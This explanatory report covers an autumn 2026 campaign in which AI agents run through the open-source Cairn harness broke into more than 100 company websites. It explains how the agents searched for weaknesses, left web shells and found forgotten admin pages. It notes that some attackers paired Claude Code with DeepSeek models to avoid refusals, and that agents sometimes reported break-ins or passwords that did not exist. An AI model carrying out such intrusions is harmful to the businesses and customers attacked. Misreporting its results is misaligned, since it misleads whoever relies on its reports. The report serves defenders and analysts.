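# The 2026 AI-agent break-ins at more than 100 company websites by a Chinese-speaking hacker

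## What happened and who reported it

On 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker began using AI agents, programs that work towards a goal by themselves over many steps, to attack websites. The agents targeted more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies. Most of the targets were online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered the campaign about a week later and followed the break-ins as they happened. NorForge and the news agency Reuters both published accounts of it on 19 October, without naming the hacker.

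Satter (2026), in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, reported for Reuters that the hacker did almost none of the work, while the agents spent hours on each site looking for a way in. Older automated attacks, which go back decades, work through a fixed list, trying common passwords or looking for one known flaw, and a person takes over when the program finds something. Fagerland told Satter that he had previously assumed such agents would need at least some supervision. He now takes the campaign as evidence that commercially available agents can carry out a complex intrusion from start to finish, and he estimated the cost in AI use at about $50 per successful break-in.

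### The terms

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer written requests with more text. If you ask one for a letter to your landlord about a broken boiler, it writes the letter, but you have to send it. An AI agent is a language model that someone has given a goal and tools, and it takes repeated steps towards the goal without being told each one. An agent could find the landlord's address, send the letter, check the inbox for a reply and write again a week later if none had come. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as systems that can run autonomously for long periods. Agents are well suited to hacking because much of it consists of trying something, reading the error message and trying something else.

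A model needs other software, called a harness, to open a web page or send a letter. The harness gives the model its tools, memory and tasks. Many harnesses can run models from several companies, so the name of a harness is not enough to identify the model it ran.

The harness in this case was Cairn, which coordinates several agents working towards one stated goal. It is open source, so anyone may read, copy and run its code. The operator chooses the targets and starts the agents from a web page called the control panel. Each task on the panel is called a project and usually has one target and one goal.

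Companies that rent out models charge by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word, so customers pay for everything an agent reads and writes, whether or not it completes its task. Open-weight models can be used without a rental company, because their makers publish the model files and anyone with strong enough computers can run them. The maker of an open-weight model therefore cannot cut off a user it disapproves of.

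Much of the software that criminals use for this work has a lawful purpose. In a penetration test, a company asks specialists to attack its own systems and report the weak points. The specialists do nearly the same things as criminals, but with the owner's permission, and a harness can't reliably check whether that permission was given.

A breach is any unauthorised access to a system, whether or not the intruder takes data. Intruders often first leave a web shell, a hidden file on the web server that lets them return and run commands. Fixing the flaw they used to get in does not remove this access. An online card skimmer is code hidden in a shop's checkout page that copies payment details as customers type them.

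### Why criminals attack online shops

Online shops are attractive targets in large part because of what the skimmer can collect. A checkout page takes each customer's card number, expiry date and security code in one form. The skimmer copies these details before the shop has processed anything, so even a shop that stores no card numbers is exposed. A shop also has to stay open to strangers at all hours, and its search box, login, basket and payment form all accept input that an attacker can tamper with.

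Thieves can also readily sell stolen card records through "carding shops", which are illegal marketplaces for payment data. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) describes a later, separate theft. Of the 737,793 card numbers stolen, 400,250 had not expired and 184,965 came with the security code. SOCRadar, the security company that found the data, had not seen it on sale, but the thief had already arranged it in the eight columns that carding shops use.

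The Chinese-speaking operator seems to have been at an earlier stage of the same business. Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026), NorForge's own account of the campaign, describes the apparent aim as gaining lasting access to shopping and payment systems in order to make money from it later. The operator chose targets with some care. One typical task covered shopping sites in the four target countries with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million. Software had already confirmed that each site would accept an order, which ruled out dead shops and demonstration pages with no customers to steal from.

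### From 25 September to 19 October

On 22 September the Israeli firm Gambit Security published a report on a different set of attacks, in which AI agents had been stealing payment cards from online retailers since July. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, named the three harnesses that the thief had used, including Cairn. Fagerland knew that people often leave the web pages of such tools unprotected, so he went looking for open ones.

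The Chinese-speaking operator's agents began their campaign on 25 September, three days after Gambit's report. Fagerland made his first finds around 2 October, a week into the campaign. He had only a handful of open Cairn panels at first, but more came online as he repeated his scans. He eventually counted more than 20 that were probably in criminal use, belonging to several operators. Satter mentions one who stole a trove of credit card data and another who tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

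The Chinese-speaking operator was the busiest of them. Fagerland linked 14 of the panels to one cluster of activity, which he labelled AIA0001 (for "AI Activity"). By the end of the week before publication, around 16 October, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites, or nearly sixty new sites a day over three weeks. About one attempt in twelve succeeded. Fagerland gives a slightly lower figure of over 1,100 projects on the 14 panels. Both figures could be right, because a project is not quite the same as a site, and at that pace a higher count made two days later would account for the difference.

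NorForge showed Reuters its report in advance, and both published their accounts on Monday, 19 October. The campaign may not have ended by then. Fagerland was still withholding the addresses of the panels until someone could take the panels down.

Other outlets covered the story within a day, many by republishing the Reuters text. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, ran it as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Nearly all public information about the campaign comes from Fagerland's observations and Reuters' checks of them, so the number of articles is a poor guide to the amount of evidence.

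### Who established what

NorForge is a Norwegian-led company whose founder and chief executive is Einar Oftedal. Fagerland has analysed malicious software for nearly 30 years, according to *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026), an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid. *Einar Oftedal*, a podcast guest profile from mnemonic, lists senior posts at the security firms Symantec, NortonLifeLock and Blue Coat, and earlier work on building up Norway's national cyber defences. Both have a record in the field, but they also run a security business, which gains from an alarming discovery, so it matters how much of the account someone outside NorForge has checked.

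NorForge discovered the panels, grouped 14 of them under one label, described how the agents worked and estimated what they cost. The victims' names did not come from NorForge. An open panel shows the target, the weaknesses the agents have found and sometimes passwords, and Fagerland blacked out such details to avoid helping other intruders.

Reuters identified the victims by independently reviewing the operator's activity in Cairn. Its reporters then contacted the companies, including the tractor maker Deere, the appliance maker SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. Reuters read the same records as Fagerland, so its review is not separate evidence of the attacks. The companies' replies come from outside those records. Deere and SharkNinja each said they had dealt with an incident, and two smaller businesses acknowledged that an intruder had got in. Cummins said only that it was investigating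 a report about a supplier's website. Most of the others did not answer, so the evidence for those break-ins is the Cairn records alone. Reuters could not determine how much data, if any, left the companies' systems.

Cairn's author, known only by the social media name le1xia0, confirmed receiving a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions. In a post on X, the author had described Cairn as "an innovative type of multi-agent architecture" that was not meant for hacking, and disowned any harmful use. Security researchers differ somewhat on its purpose. Sela calls Cairn an autonomous penetration testing engine, which would mean it was built to break into systems. Fagerland considers that description not entirely accurate. He describes Cairn as a general problem-solving engine that moves step by step from a starting point to a defined goal, and says people use it for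 break-ins, among other things. His reading supports the author's account of the design, and is consistent with Satter's observation that the platform is popular with hackers.

Gambit Security's report is about the card thefts that began in July, and the company had no part in discovering the 100-company campaign. The two cases have different dates, victims and figures, though they are easy to confuse because both involve Cairn, online shops and instructions in Chinese. The evidence is also separate, since Sela worked from a server that the card thief had used and Fagerland worked from open control panels.

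Satter writes of one hacker throughout, but Fagerland is less definite about whether the operator was one person or several. His report calls AIA0001 both an "actor" and a "group". He linked a set of control panels by their similar targets, language and instructions. A small team could run 14 panels, but so could one person, particularly one who had automated the supply of new tasks, as this operator apparently had. Fagerland is highly confident that AIA0001's activity is malicious, but that judgement doesn't establish how many people were involved.

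### What "Chinese-speaking" means

The description "Chinese-speaking" comes from the panels, where the operator set out the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland also recorded Chinese as the language of the cluster. This is evidence of the language the tasks were written in, not of the operator's nationality or place of residence, since people also read and write Chinese in Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and emigrant communities around the world. The operator may not even know Chinese, because any current model can translate a short instruction in seconds. But a disguise seems unlikely, because the operator left the panels open by mistake, as Colliander points out, and probably did not expect outsiders to read them.

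Some headlines soon called the hacker Chinese, though Reuters and NorForge had described the hacker only as Chinese-speaking. Examples include Fadilpašić (2026), *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, and Tom's Hardware's *A Chinese hacker used AI agents to break into more than 100*.

Linking an attack to the Chinese state takes more evidence than linking it to a Chinese hacker, but investigators sometimes do so. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* covers an earlier wave of attacks on about 30 organisations, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could investigate the attackers' accounts because they were using its models. Outsiders who have only files and language to work from tend to reach vaguer conclusions. In *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, analysts at the security company Tenable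 weighed three explanations for a campaign against Taiwan that became public in August 2026: a state operation, a contractor close to the state, and a false flag, meaning someone posing as Chinese. They leaned towards a contractor or a patriotic hacker but could not exclude the state.

Neither Fagerland nor Satter attributes the 100-company campaign to a state. All the criminal panels Fagerland found appeared to be run for financial gain, and he saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on any of them. He cautions, however, that state hackers would be expected to know how to secure a dashboard. His search could only find unsecured panels, so it shows little about who else uses Cairn. For AIA0001, the choice of targets is better evidence of motive, because checkout pages are worth much more to a thief than to an intelligence service.

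## How the researcher could watch the hacker

Fagerland could watch the attacks because the operator's control panels were ordinary web pages, and 14 of them had no password. Anyone who had the address of one of those 14 could open it and see what the operator saw, including the list of targets and the agents' notes on each.

### Finding the panels

Gambit's report had given Fagerland three harnesses to look for: Hermes, Strix and Cairn. He searched with Shodan and Censys, two commercial services that work somewhat like Google but list machines instead of articles. Their computers contact one internet address after another and record the responses. Copies of the same program tend to produce similar pages, so a researcher who knows what Cairn's page looks like can search for every address that returns it, without breaking into anything.

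Most of the harnesses Fagerland found required a login, but quite a few did not, and Cairn was among the most neglected. Fagerland says he searched for the panels deliberately, prompted by Gambit's report, although Fadda (2026) writes in *Dentro Cairn*, an Italian account of the case, that Fagerland came across them by chance. Other people, including other criminals, could have made the same search.

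Lawful users of AI tools make mistakes similar to the Chinese-speaking operator's. LiteLLM is a program that passes a company's requests on to various AI models and holds the keys to the company's accounts with the model makers. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the open internet, 294 of which still accepted the example administrator key.

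Fagerland missed the campaign's first week, but a Cairn panel lists completed projects as well as active ones, so he could presumably read about the earlier attacks. He could follow later attacks as they happened, because the agents post each discovery to the project's page.

### Sorting the panels

Fagerland found many Cairn panels within a few days. He set aside those that were empty, required a password, or appeared to be demonstrations or the work of legitimate penetration testers. That left more than 20 that he judged likely to be malicious.

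Fagerland could not be certain about every panel, because a test is lawful only with the client's permission, which is usually in a contract kept elsewhere. The choice of targets is probably the best clue, since a tester works only for clients who have agreed to the test and so has a fairly short list. AIA0001 had over 1,100 projects, mainly against shops and payment systems, and no testing firm could plausibly have had permission from so many unrelated businesses. This helps to explain why Fagerland has high confidence that the group is malicious. Panels with only three or four targets must be much harder to judge, and he may have misclassified a few.

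He also looked for signs that several panels had the same owner. Security researchers call a set of linked activity a cluster, and they usually label it long before they know who is behind it. The AIA0001 panels had similar targets, language and instructions, and most seemed to share a hosting provider, Cgi Global Limited. The shared provider and language are weak evidence by themselves, since a hosting company rents machines to many unrelated customers and many hackers write Chinese. Similar instructions are less likely to be a coincidence, but criminals copy and sell each other's methods, so two buyers of the same instructions could look like one group. Fagerland therefore calls the link between the 14 panels likely, and reserves "high confidence" for the judgement that the activity is malicious.

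The group had roughly 80 projects on each panel, far too many to enter conveniently by hand. Fagerland says most of the targets were in the United States, Japan and Australia. His summary doesn't mention Canada, but the typical task he published does, so Canadian shops were probably a smaller share.

### The other groups

Satter reports about two dozen malicious panels, so AIA0001's 14 would leave around ten for everyone else. Fagerland sorted much of the activity into a handful of clusters. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three groups that used Cairn to gain lasting access to systems or to steal money. Fadda also describes three groups, each with a different strategy.

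Satter mentions both the card thief among these operators and the one in Gambit's report, but does not connect them. He reports no success for the operator who tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. A thief can move stolen cryptocurrency almost at once, but has to find a buyer for card records. Of these groups, AIA0001 would have had to wait longest for its money, because access to a shop earns nothing until someone uses or sells it.

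Another operator, unrelated to AIA0001, gave projects names that did not identify the targets, so Fagerland could publish a picture of that operator's panel without exposing anyone.

Some press figures are also confusing because there were several groups. Arghire's summary refers to "hundreds of organizations" hit, while the headline gives a figure of over 100. The larger number may include failed attempts or other groups' victims. Satter's figure of more than 100 companies covers only the Chinese-speaking operator.

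### How far to trust the records

A panel contains the tasks, the agents' reports and any "goal met" marks on projects. The tasks are good evidence of what the operator wanted, because the operator or the operator's software wrote them. The reports and marks are weaker evidence, because they depend on the agents' own accounts of what they did.

The record Fagerland published of an attack on a major American online retailer ends with "goal met" and a note that the agents had placed a web shell on the site. The agents could be wrong about this. For example, a server might accept the file and delete it a second later when a virus scanner flags it. Language models also sometimes claim successes that never happened. Anthropic found that Claude had sometimes claimed, in the earlier attacks on about 30 organisations, to have obtained passwords that did not work. Satter writes that in one especially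 elaborate break-in the agents "reported" tricking the server, which leaves open whether they did.

Fagerland's team therefore checked some of the results outside the panels. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), the researchers examined some of the attacked sites directly and found the intruders' access tools there. This is the strongest evidence from NorForge because finding a web shell on a victim's server doesn't rely on an agent's account, though the check covered only some of the listed sites.

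The researchers also ran an automated check on the hundreds of secrets that the panels exposed, meaning passwords and keys that let one program log in to another. Radar Digital reports that the tool classed 11% as valid, which would be 22 secrets even if there were only 200 in total. The agents did not necessarily invent the other 89%, since people change passwords, keys expire and automated tools can test only some kinds of secret. A valid secret does not always prove a break-in either, because some belonged to the attackers. One task gave away full control of the server where an attacker stored data.

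The companies' replies are a better test. None of the five that answered Reuters disputed the records, though five is a small share of more than 100, and companies that answer reporters may not be typical. Still, a company that had looked and found no intruder would have had good reason to say so. The replies also make it very unlikely that the panels were fake, such as a decoy set up to waste researchers' time.

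A correct "goal met" mark can still make a breach sound worse than it was. SharkNinja, for instance, said the intruder had reached only a separate site with product support information. The mark means that the agents met the operator's goal, and operators set different goals. One might count a project as complete when the agents find a working password, and another only when they have lasting control of the server. Radar Digital reports that NorForge estimated a success rate of about 10% and warned that the groups' criteria differed. The rate is therefore of little use for comparing groups.

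For AIA0001, 10% of just over 1,100 projects is about 110, which agrees well with Reuters' figure of more than 100 companies. But the agreement adds little confidence, because both figures seem to rest largely on the same marks. A few of the listed companies were probably never broken into. The true total could also be higher, since the operator may have run other password-protected panels that Fagerland could not see.

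### 1,100 projects and 1,200 sites

NorForge's and Reuters' counts may be closer than they look. Fagerland wrote "over 1100" projects and Satter wrote "more than 1,200" sites, and both figures are minimums. For example, true counts of 1,190 projects and 1,210 sites would fit both descriptions and differ by only 20.

The rest of the gap could come from the later date of Reuters' count or from the difference between a project and a site. The typical task that Fagerland published refers to websites in the plural, so some projects may have covered more than one site, which would make the number of sites higher than the number of projects. Repeated attempts on the same site could each be a new project, which would make it lower. Neither Fagerland nor Satter explains the gap, but it hardly changes the estimate of the campaign's size, and 1,200 is a reasonable single figure for the sites attacked.

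### Warning the victims and removing the panels

The open panels also put the victims at risk, because any visitor could use the same way into their sites as the agents. Fagerland redacted what he published and withheld the panels' addresses, but this gave the victims only limited protection. He named both Cairn and the two search services in his report, so a determined reader could repeat the search. Publishing with the details removed still seems a reasonable compromise. Waiting until every panel was offline would have left shop owners unaware that they needed to check their sites, and other people may already have been looking for the panels, since Gambit had published the name Cairn in September.

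NorForge was working with Reuters to notify the affected organisations, according to Radar Digital. News agencies don't usually help with this, but Reuters had identified the victims and needed to contact them for comment anyway. Warning more than 100 companies in four countries is slow. A small shop may have no security staff, and an unexpected email about a break-in looks a lot like a scam.

NorForge could not switch off the panels itself because they ran on rented machines. It had to ask the hosting providers to do it, and some respond much faster than others. Radar Digital reports that some panels stayed reachable during the investigation. Removing a panel may not stop an operator for long, because Cairn is free to copy, and new panels kept coming online while Fagerland was scanning.

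Taking down a panel also doesn't remove a web shell that is already on a shop's server. The companies on the list had to find and remove the web shells themselves, so the warning mattered more to them than the takedown.

Open panels also put legitimate testers' clients at risk. Fagerland found many apparently lawful penetration tests on them. A company that orders such a test expects to receive a list of its weaknesses in private and then fix them. On an open panel, a criminal can read that list before the company does, perhaps while the test is still running. Fagerland did not name the testers because that would have pointed others to their clients, but he called it "highly problematic" to put real customers' tests on an unsecured panel.

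Criminals kept using Cairn after NorForge's report. Five weeks later, on 23 November, *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) described an attack on an AI application for medical imaging. After a day of failed attempts, the agents broke in using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed.

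## How the agents worked from a short instruction to a break-in

The agents got their working method from Cairn, a program its developer publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub under the account name oritera. A later version of the Cairn page links to the X account le1xia0, so both accounts presumably belong to the same person.

### Facts, intents and hints

oritera's *Cairn*, the project's own description, presents the program as a way of solving problems where you know the starting point and can recognise success, but don't know the route between them. Mathematical proofs are one example and penetration tests are another. Cairn's name for the starting point is the origin, and its name for the desired result is the goal. In a penetration test the origin might be the address of a website, and the goal might be control of the server behind it.

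The agents find the route by posting facts and intents on a shared board. Facts are what they have discovered, and intents are what seems worth trying next. A person following the project can add a hint at any time, and the agents take it into account when they next read the board.

At the start of a project, an agent tries to reach the goal directly, which may be enough if the problem is easy. If that fails, an agent reads the whole board and judges whether the goal has been met. If it hasn't, the agent posts new intents. Other agents each take one intent, try it and post a fact about the result. The cycle repeats until an agent judges that the project has reached its goal, time runs out or someone stops it.

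Suppose a customer wants to find a missing parcel. The origin is a tracking number and a complaint that nothing has arrived, and the goal is to learn who has the parcel now. An agent looks up the number and posts the fact that the courier recorded a delivery on Wednesday afternoon. That doesn't meet the goal, so an agent posts three intents: ask the next-door neighbours, look at the courier's delivery photo and check the address on the order. Three agents take one each. The neighbours don't have the parcel. The photo shows a green door, but the customer's door is white. The order gives the house number as 41, but the customer lives at 14.

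The next agent to read the board posts that it intends to write to number 41. Meanwhile, the customer adds a hint that number 41 is a block of flats with a caretaker. An agent writes to the caretaker, who has the parcel in the office, and this completes the project. The neighbours' answer is useful too, because no later agent has to ask them again.

None of the agents has a speciality, so any of them could have done any of these tasks. Cairn's scheduler hands out work, but no agent is in charge. The agents coordinate only through the board, without sending each other messages. Ants do something similar when they follow scent trails left by other ants.

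Other free tools for penetration tests divide the work among specialist agents under a coordinator. Help Net Security's *BlacksmithAI* describes a tool whose specialists map the target, scan it, assess its weaknesses, exploit them and examine what an intruder could reach afterwards. OODA Loop's *PentAGI* describes one with a coordinator and three specialists. This division suits work that follows a fixed order, but a break-in often doesn't, since an agent testing one weakness may learn something that changes the direction of the whole search.

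The board also makes long projects easier. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and in a long session it may lose track of what it did hours earlier. Cairn's agents don't have to remember a whole day's work. The software site dev.co describes them as stateless, meaning they keep nothing in memory between tasks. Each one reads the board, does its task and reports back.

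Mistakes can spread from one agent to the next. Cairn's description defines a fact as a confirmed finding, but the agent that posts a fact is normally the one that confirms it, and later agents build on it. The "goal met" marks have the same weakness.

Cairn passes the tasks to one of three existing agent programs, Claude Code, Codex or Pi, and has no language model of its own. The campaign against more than 100 companies appears to have used a mixture of Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

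Agents writing ordinary software have also coordinated this way. *An Accidental Blackboard*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes agents that began to coordinate through the changes they saved to a shared store of code, though nobody had told them to. When the team had them save less often, the agents lost their steady flow of updates. The article's author has since started building a proper board for coding agents.

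Cairn's first success was in hacking, though. Its developer entered it in a penetration testing contest with 610 teams, run by the Chinese technology company Tencent. The complete system ran for the first time at four o'clock that morning. It had no specialised hacking tools, but it was the only entry to solve all 54 problems. It finished third overall, presumably because the score also depended on something else, such as speed. Contest organisers build a weakness into every problem, whereas a real shop may have none that an agent can find. This helps to explain why the same program succeeded against only about one in twelve of the Chinese-speaking operator's targets.

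### From a list of shops to lasting access

The campaign began with the operator's list of working shops in four countries. Playwright, a free browser-control program that developers normally use to test their own pages, checked whether each shop would take an order. Such a check takes perhaps a minute, while an agent might spend hours looking for a way into a shop that no longer takes orders. Fagerland believes the operator also automated much of the next step, feeding the tasks into Cairn.

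The operator gave the agents an instruction for each target, which according to Satter outlined the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, or roughly 60 or 70 words in English. Instructions for a lawful penetration test are usually much longer, largely because they set limits. They state which systems the testers may touch, at what hours, and whom to call if something breaks, all of which a criminal can leave out.

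The operator didn't have to explain how to attack a website either. Language models have learned a great deal about web security from their training text, and Cairn provides the procedure for applying it. A short, general instruction also fits almost any shop, so the operator could probably use much the same text for hundreds of projects and change only the targets.

The agents then examined the site, posted possible weaknesses as intents and tried them. Cairn can draw a project as a branching diagram, and Fagerland published the one for the attack on a major American online retailer. Some of its branches stop short, and at least one runs from the origin to the goal. Many of the methods were probably ordinary. Fadda's list for the Cairn attacks includes two that are decades old, slipping database commands into a web form and uploading a harmful file, along with a bit of luck.

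The group's successful break-in projects took slightly under 23 hours on average, according to Radar Digital, though some may have been much quicker and others much slower. Fadda writes that the agents explored for hours and sometimes for days. The average is a poor measure of the amount of work involved, because several agents can work on one project at the same time, and a project may spend part of its time waiting for a free agent.

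At 23 hours each, one hundred break-ins would have taken about 96 days if carried out one after another. The campaign was three weeks old at the time of Satter's count, so the agents must have been attacking several sites at once. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, around fifty projects would have been running at once, or three to four on each of the 14 panels. One person could hardly have directed that many by hand around the clock.

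Hours of failed attempts would normally leave odd requests in the website's logs. A company with security staff might notice them and block the source, but many online shops have nobody who reads the logs.

For this operator, success generally meant leaving a way back in, such as a web shell. Agents whose goal is lasting access have nothing more to do once they have it, so a project would naturally end there. Collecting card details would probably have required a new project with a different goal.

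### The company whose main site held

In one of the attacks that impressed Fagerland, according to Satter, the agents could not find a weakness in a big company's main public application. They searched digital records for other systems connected with the company and found an administration page that anyone on the internet could reach. The page had a subtle flaw in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, the agents reported that they had used the flaw to make the server run their commands.

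Fagerland told Satter that such solutions are not easy to come up with. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he said. A script kiddie is a beginner who runs other people's attack programs without understanding them.

Human hackers know this approach well. A large company may have hundreds of web addresses, including old test sites and pages that a supplier set up years ago, and it usually protects its main site best. Penetration testers therefore routinely look for forgotten pages. With AI agents, an attacker can now do the same for every company on a long list. A person with 1,200 possible targets would probably have given up on this company after a few hours and moved on to an easier one.

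Cairn's design encourages persistence because each failed attempt becomes a fact on the board, and the agents keep proposing intents until the goal is met. But persistence can't fully explain the break-in, since an older attack program could also run all day, but would have stayed on the main site with its fixed list. These agents searched for another way in, and when they found one, they had to interpret the server's responses well enough to adjust each new attempt.

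The case is probably not typical, since Fagerland chose it as an impressive one. Roughly nine in ten projects failed even though their agents had the same method and much the same instructions. The attack is better evidence of what the agents could do at their best than of what they usually did. Still, a company that has secured its main site can't assume an attacker will stop there, and this company's good defences only delayed the agents by some hours.

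### What the operator still did

Satter's remark that the hacker did almost none of the work fairly describes the break-ins themselves, but the operator had much to do beforehand. Somebody had to decide that online shops were worth attacking, choose the countries and the range of traffic, and state the goal. The operator also needed software to check the shops and create the projects, machines for at least 14 panels, and access to the language models.

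This preparation may have taken days or weeks, but the operator had to do it only once. Adding another hundred shops to the list would have taken very little extra effort. In a traditional break-in, each new target takes more of a skilled person's time, which limits how many companies a small group can attack. The operator may also have used an AI model to help write the software needed for the preparation, since current models are good at this kind of work, but the published evidence does not show who or what wrote it.

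Cairn let the operator give the agents hints during an attack. Fadda writes that no human guided the agents once they had started, which agrees with Fagerland's account. Fagerland was well placed to judge because he could read the boards, where any hints would appear. He is unlikely to have read all of the more than 1,100 boards in full, however, so the operator may have helped with a few promising targets. Regular help is much less likely, given how many projects were running at once.

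The operator also planned how to make money. An agent told to get lasting access doesn't need to know what the access is for. Someone still had to choose whether to sell the access, add a card skimmer or wait for a better opportunity, and then find buyers for any card data the skimmer collected. Agents could do parts of this too, but criminal buyers usually want to know who they are dealing with, and sellers earn their trust over time.

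The operator's one known mistake, leaving the panels open, was also in this human part of the work.

### The author's reply and the dispute over open tools

In the post on X that disowned any harmful use, le1xia0 wrote that Cairn "was not designed for hacking attacks".

Cairn's own description partly supports this, since it presents a general method and nothing in the cycle of facts and intents is specific to websites. It also states that users must work only on systems they have explicit permission to test, and that they are solely responsible for what they do.

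But the same page calls penetration testing the first field where Cairn has proved itself, and gives taking control of the target machine as an example of a goal. The developer also promotes the program with its result in a hacking contest. So le1xia0 clearly expected people to use Cairn to break into computers, with permission. The reply is convincing if "hacking attacks" means crimes, but much less convincing as a claim about what the program is for, because a lawful test and a criminal attack use the same code in the same way.

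The warning on the page can't stop anyone from misusing Cairn, and the licence does little more, because a thief has no reason to follow its terms. Cairn is free under an open-source licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version, or offers one over a network, to publish their changes. Companies that don't want to publish their changes must ask the developer for a commercial licence.

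Cairn's developer could have made misuse somewhat harder by including a check similar to one that some commercial scanning services use. Before a scan, these services ask customers to prove that they control the website, for example by placing a particular file on it. Because Cairn is open source, anyone who can program could delete the check, and a current AI model would do it in minutes. The check would therefore mostly stop careless users and people with very little skill.

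Withdrawing Cairn would not achieve much either. By the end of June, about three months before the campaign, some 1,900 GitHub users had marked the project as a favourite and 269 had copied it to their own accounts, according to dev.co. The copies would survive if the original disappeared. Criminals could also switch to PentAGI, BlacksmithAI or another free alternative.

People who publish such tools argue that defenders need them. The description of one open-source framework, *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, calls wide access to advanced tools vital for the whole security community and predicts that AI testing tools will outnumber human penetration testers by 2028. Human testers are expensive, so a small business may never hire one. A free tool could give it some idea of what an attacker would find.

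According to Colliander, Fagerland similarly advised companies to automatically test everything they have online, using agents that do the same as the attackers'. Free tools exist, so companies can do this without buying anything from NorForge.

Some companies already use AI to test their own security. *Ba Claude finne hull i koden deres. Det fant den* (roughly, "Asked Claude to find holes in their code. It did"; Leylek, 2026) describes a workshop at the Norwegian insurer Fremtind. Leylek, a developer there, got colleagues to let Claude search the company's code for security holes, and it found some. Leylek argues that if attackers use AI to break into systems, developers have to use it to find and close the holes.

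The workshop is a good argument for testing with AI, but a weaker one for publishing attack tools. The developers used a general model and needed no ready-made attack harness. They also had an advantage over any intruder because they could read the code directly and fix what they found. If most companies can get this benefit from ordinary AI products, a program like Cairn adds less than its supporters suggest.

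However, a review of the main application's code could easily have missed the weak administration page at the big company in Satter's example, because the page was separate from that application. An agent that starts from outside, as the attackers' agents did, has a better chance of finding such a page, which is the strongest reason to let lawful testers have tools like Cairn.

A company with security staff can run an open tool like this every week and fix what it finds. Many small shops won't run one at all, and they are the easiest targets for attackers who do. Open tools probably help the better-defended companies more than they help attackers, and leave these shops worse off, at least until the companies that host and build online shops do the testing for them.

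## Which AI models were used and how sure we can be

The agents in the 100-company campaign probably ran mainly on models from DeepSeek, and it is unclear whether they used Claude at all. Satter reported a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, but Claude Code is a harness, not a model, and people can run other companies' models in it. InternetUA's *ШІ самостійно зламав понад 100 сайтів* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the Reuters story, mistakenly calls the two a tandem of models.

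### Claude Code and Claude

Anthropic makes Claude Code mainly for software developers. The program runs on the user's computer, where it can open files and run commands. Claude, the model, runs on servers elsewhere. When a user sets a task, Claude Code sends it to a model, gets back a next step, carries it out and reports the result to the model.

Claude Code normally uses Claude, but a user can direct it to a different model. Similarly, Google still handles your Gmail messages when you read them in Microsoft's Outlook program. If someone uses Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, the DeepSeek model handles the requests and none of them go to Claude.

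The names of the workers in the Cairn panels suggest that this happened. Workers are the agent programs that Cairn gives tasks to. Fadda gives two of the names that NorForge found. One combines Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model. The other combines Pi, another agent program, with DeepSeek and OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through a single account. Neither name includes a Claude model. The first would also explain the "mixture" that Satter described, with Claude Code as the harness and DeepSeek as the model.

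Other attackers have used the same pairing. The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign by suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro did the reasoning and Claude Code carried out the commands. An attacker who combines them gets a well-developed harness without paying for Claude models or running into their refusals.

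Some of the operator's agents may still have used Claude. Claude Code runs Claude unless the user changes the setting, and Fadda gives the two names only as examples, so there were probably others. He also doesn't say whose panels the names came from, and since NorForge was watching several operators, one or both could have come from another operator's panel. Satter's remark is specifically about the Chinese-speaking operator, which strengthens the link to DeepSeek, but he and Fadda both relied on Fagerland.

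### What a worker's name can prove

According to Fadda, Fagerland cautioned that the workers' names were only clues, and that he had no invoices or other proof of which model did each piece of work. Whoever sets up the panel presumably chooses the names, and a worker could keep its old name after the operator switched it to another model. Someone who copied another person's set-up might also copy the names.

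The names are probably right in most cases. Deliberately false ones seem unlikely, because accurate names help anyone running many workers tell them apart.

Even a correct name may not identify the exact version of a model. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026) lists a version dated 17 October, three weeks into the campaign, that DeepSeek supplies under the general name "deepseek-flash". A worker could therefore have run on one version in September and another in late October under the same name. Both would be DeepSeek's models, but the difference would matter to a researcher testing how readily the model helps with attacks, because a new version may refuse more or fewer requests.

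Billing records would be better evidence, because the company that supplies the model creates them and has to record the right model to charge the right price. An operator can't change them by renaming a worker. Fagerland's cost estimate of about $5,000 fits a cheap model such as DeepSeek's, but he may have used DeepSeek's prices to calculate it, in which case it isn't evidence of which model was used.

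A bill from a middleman can also name the wrong model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on harmful uses of Claude that the company found, describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude. The group secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. Its receipts would presumably have listed Claude, and customers would have believed them.

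Researchers sometimes remain unsure even when they have files from the attacker's own machine. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, studied a hacker who had set up four AI coding tools. The team could not verify how the hacker had used one of them, because the hacker had limited what that tool stored. The hacker had set up another, Qwen Code, with four families of Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi, but had opened it only twice, which looks more like a trial than regular use.

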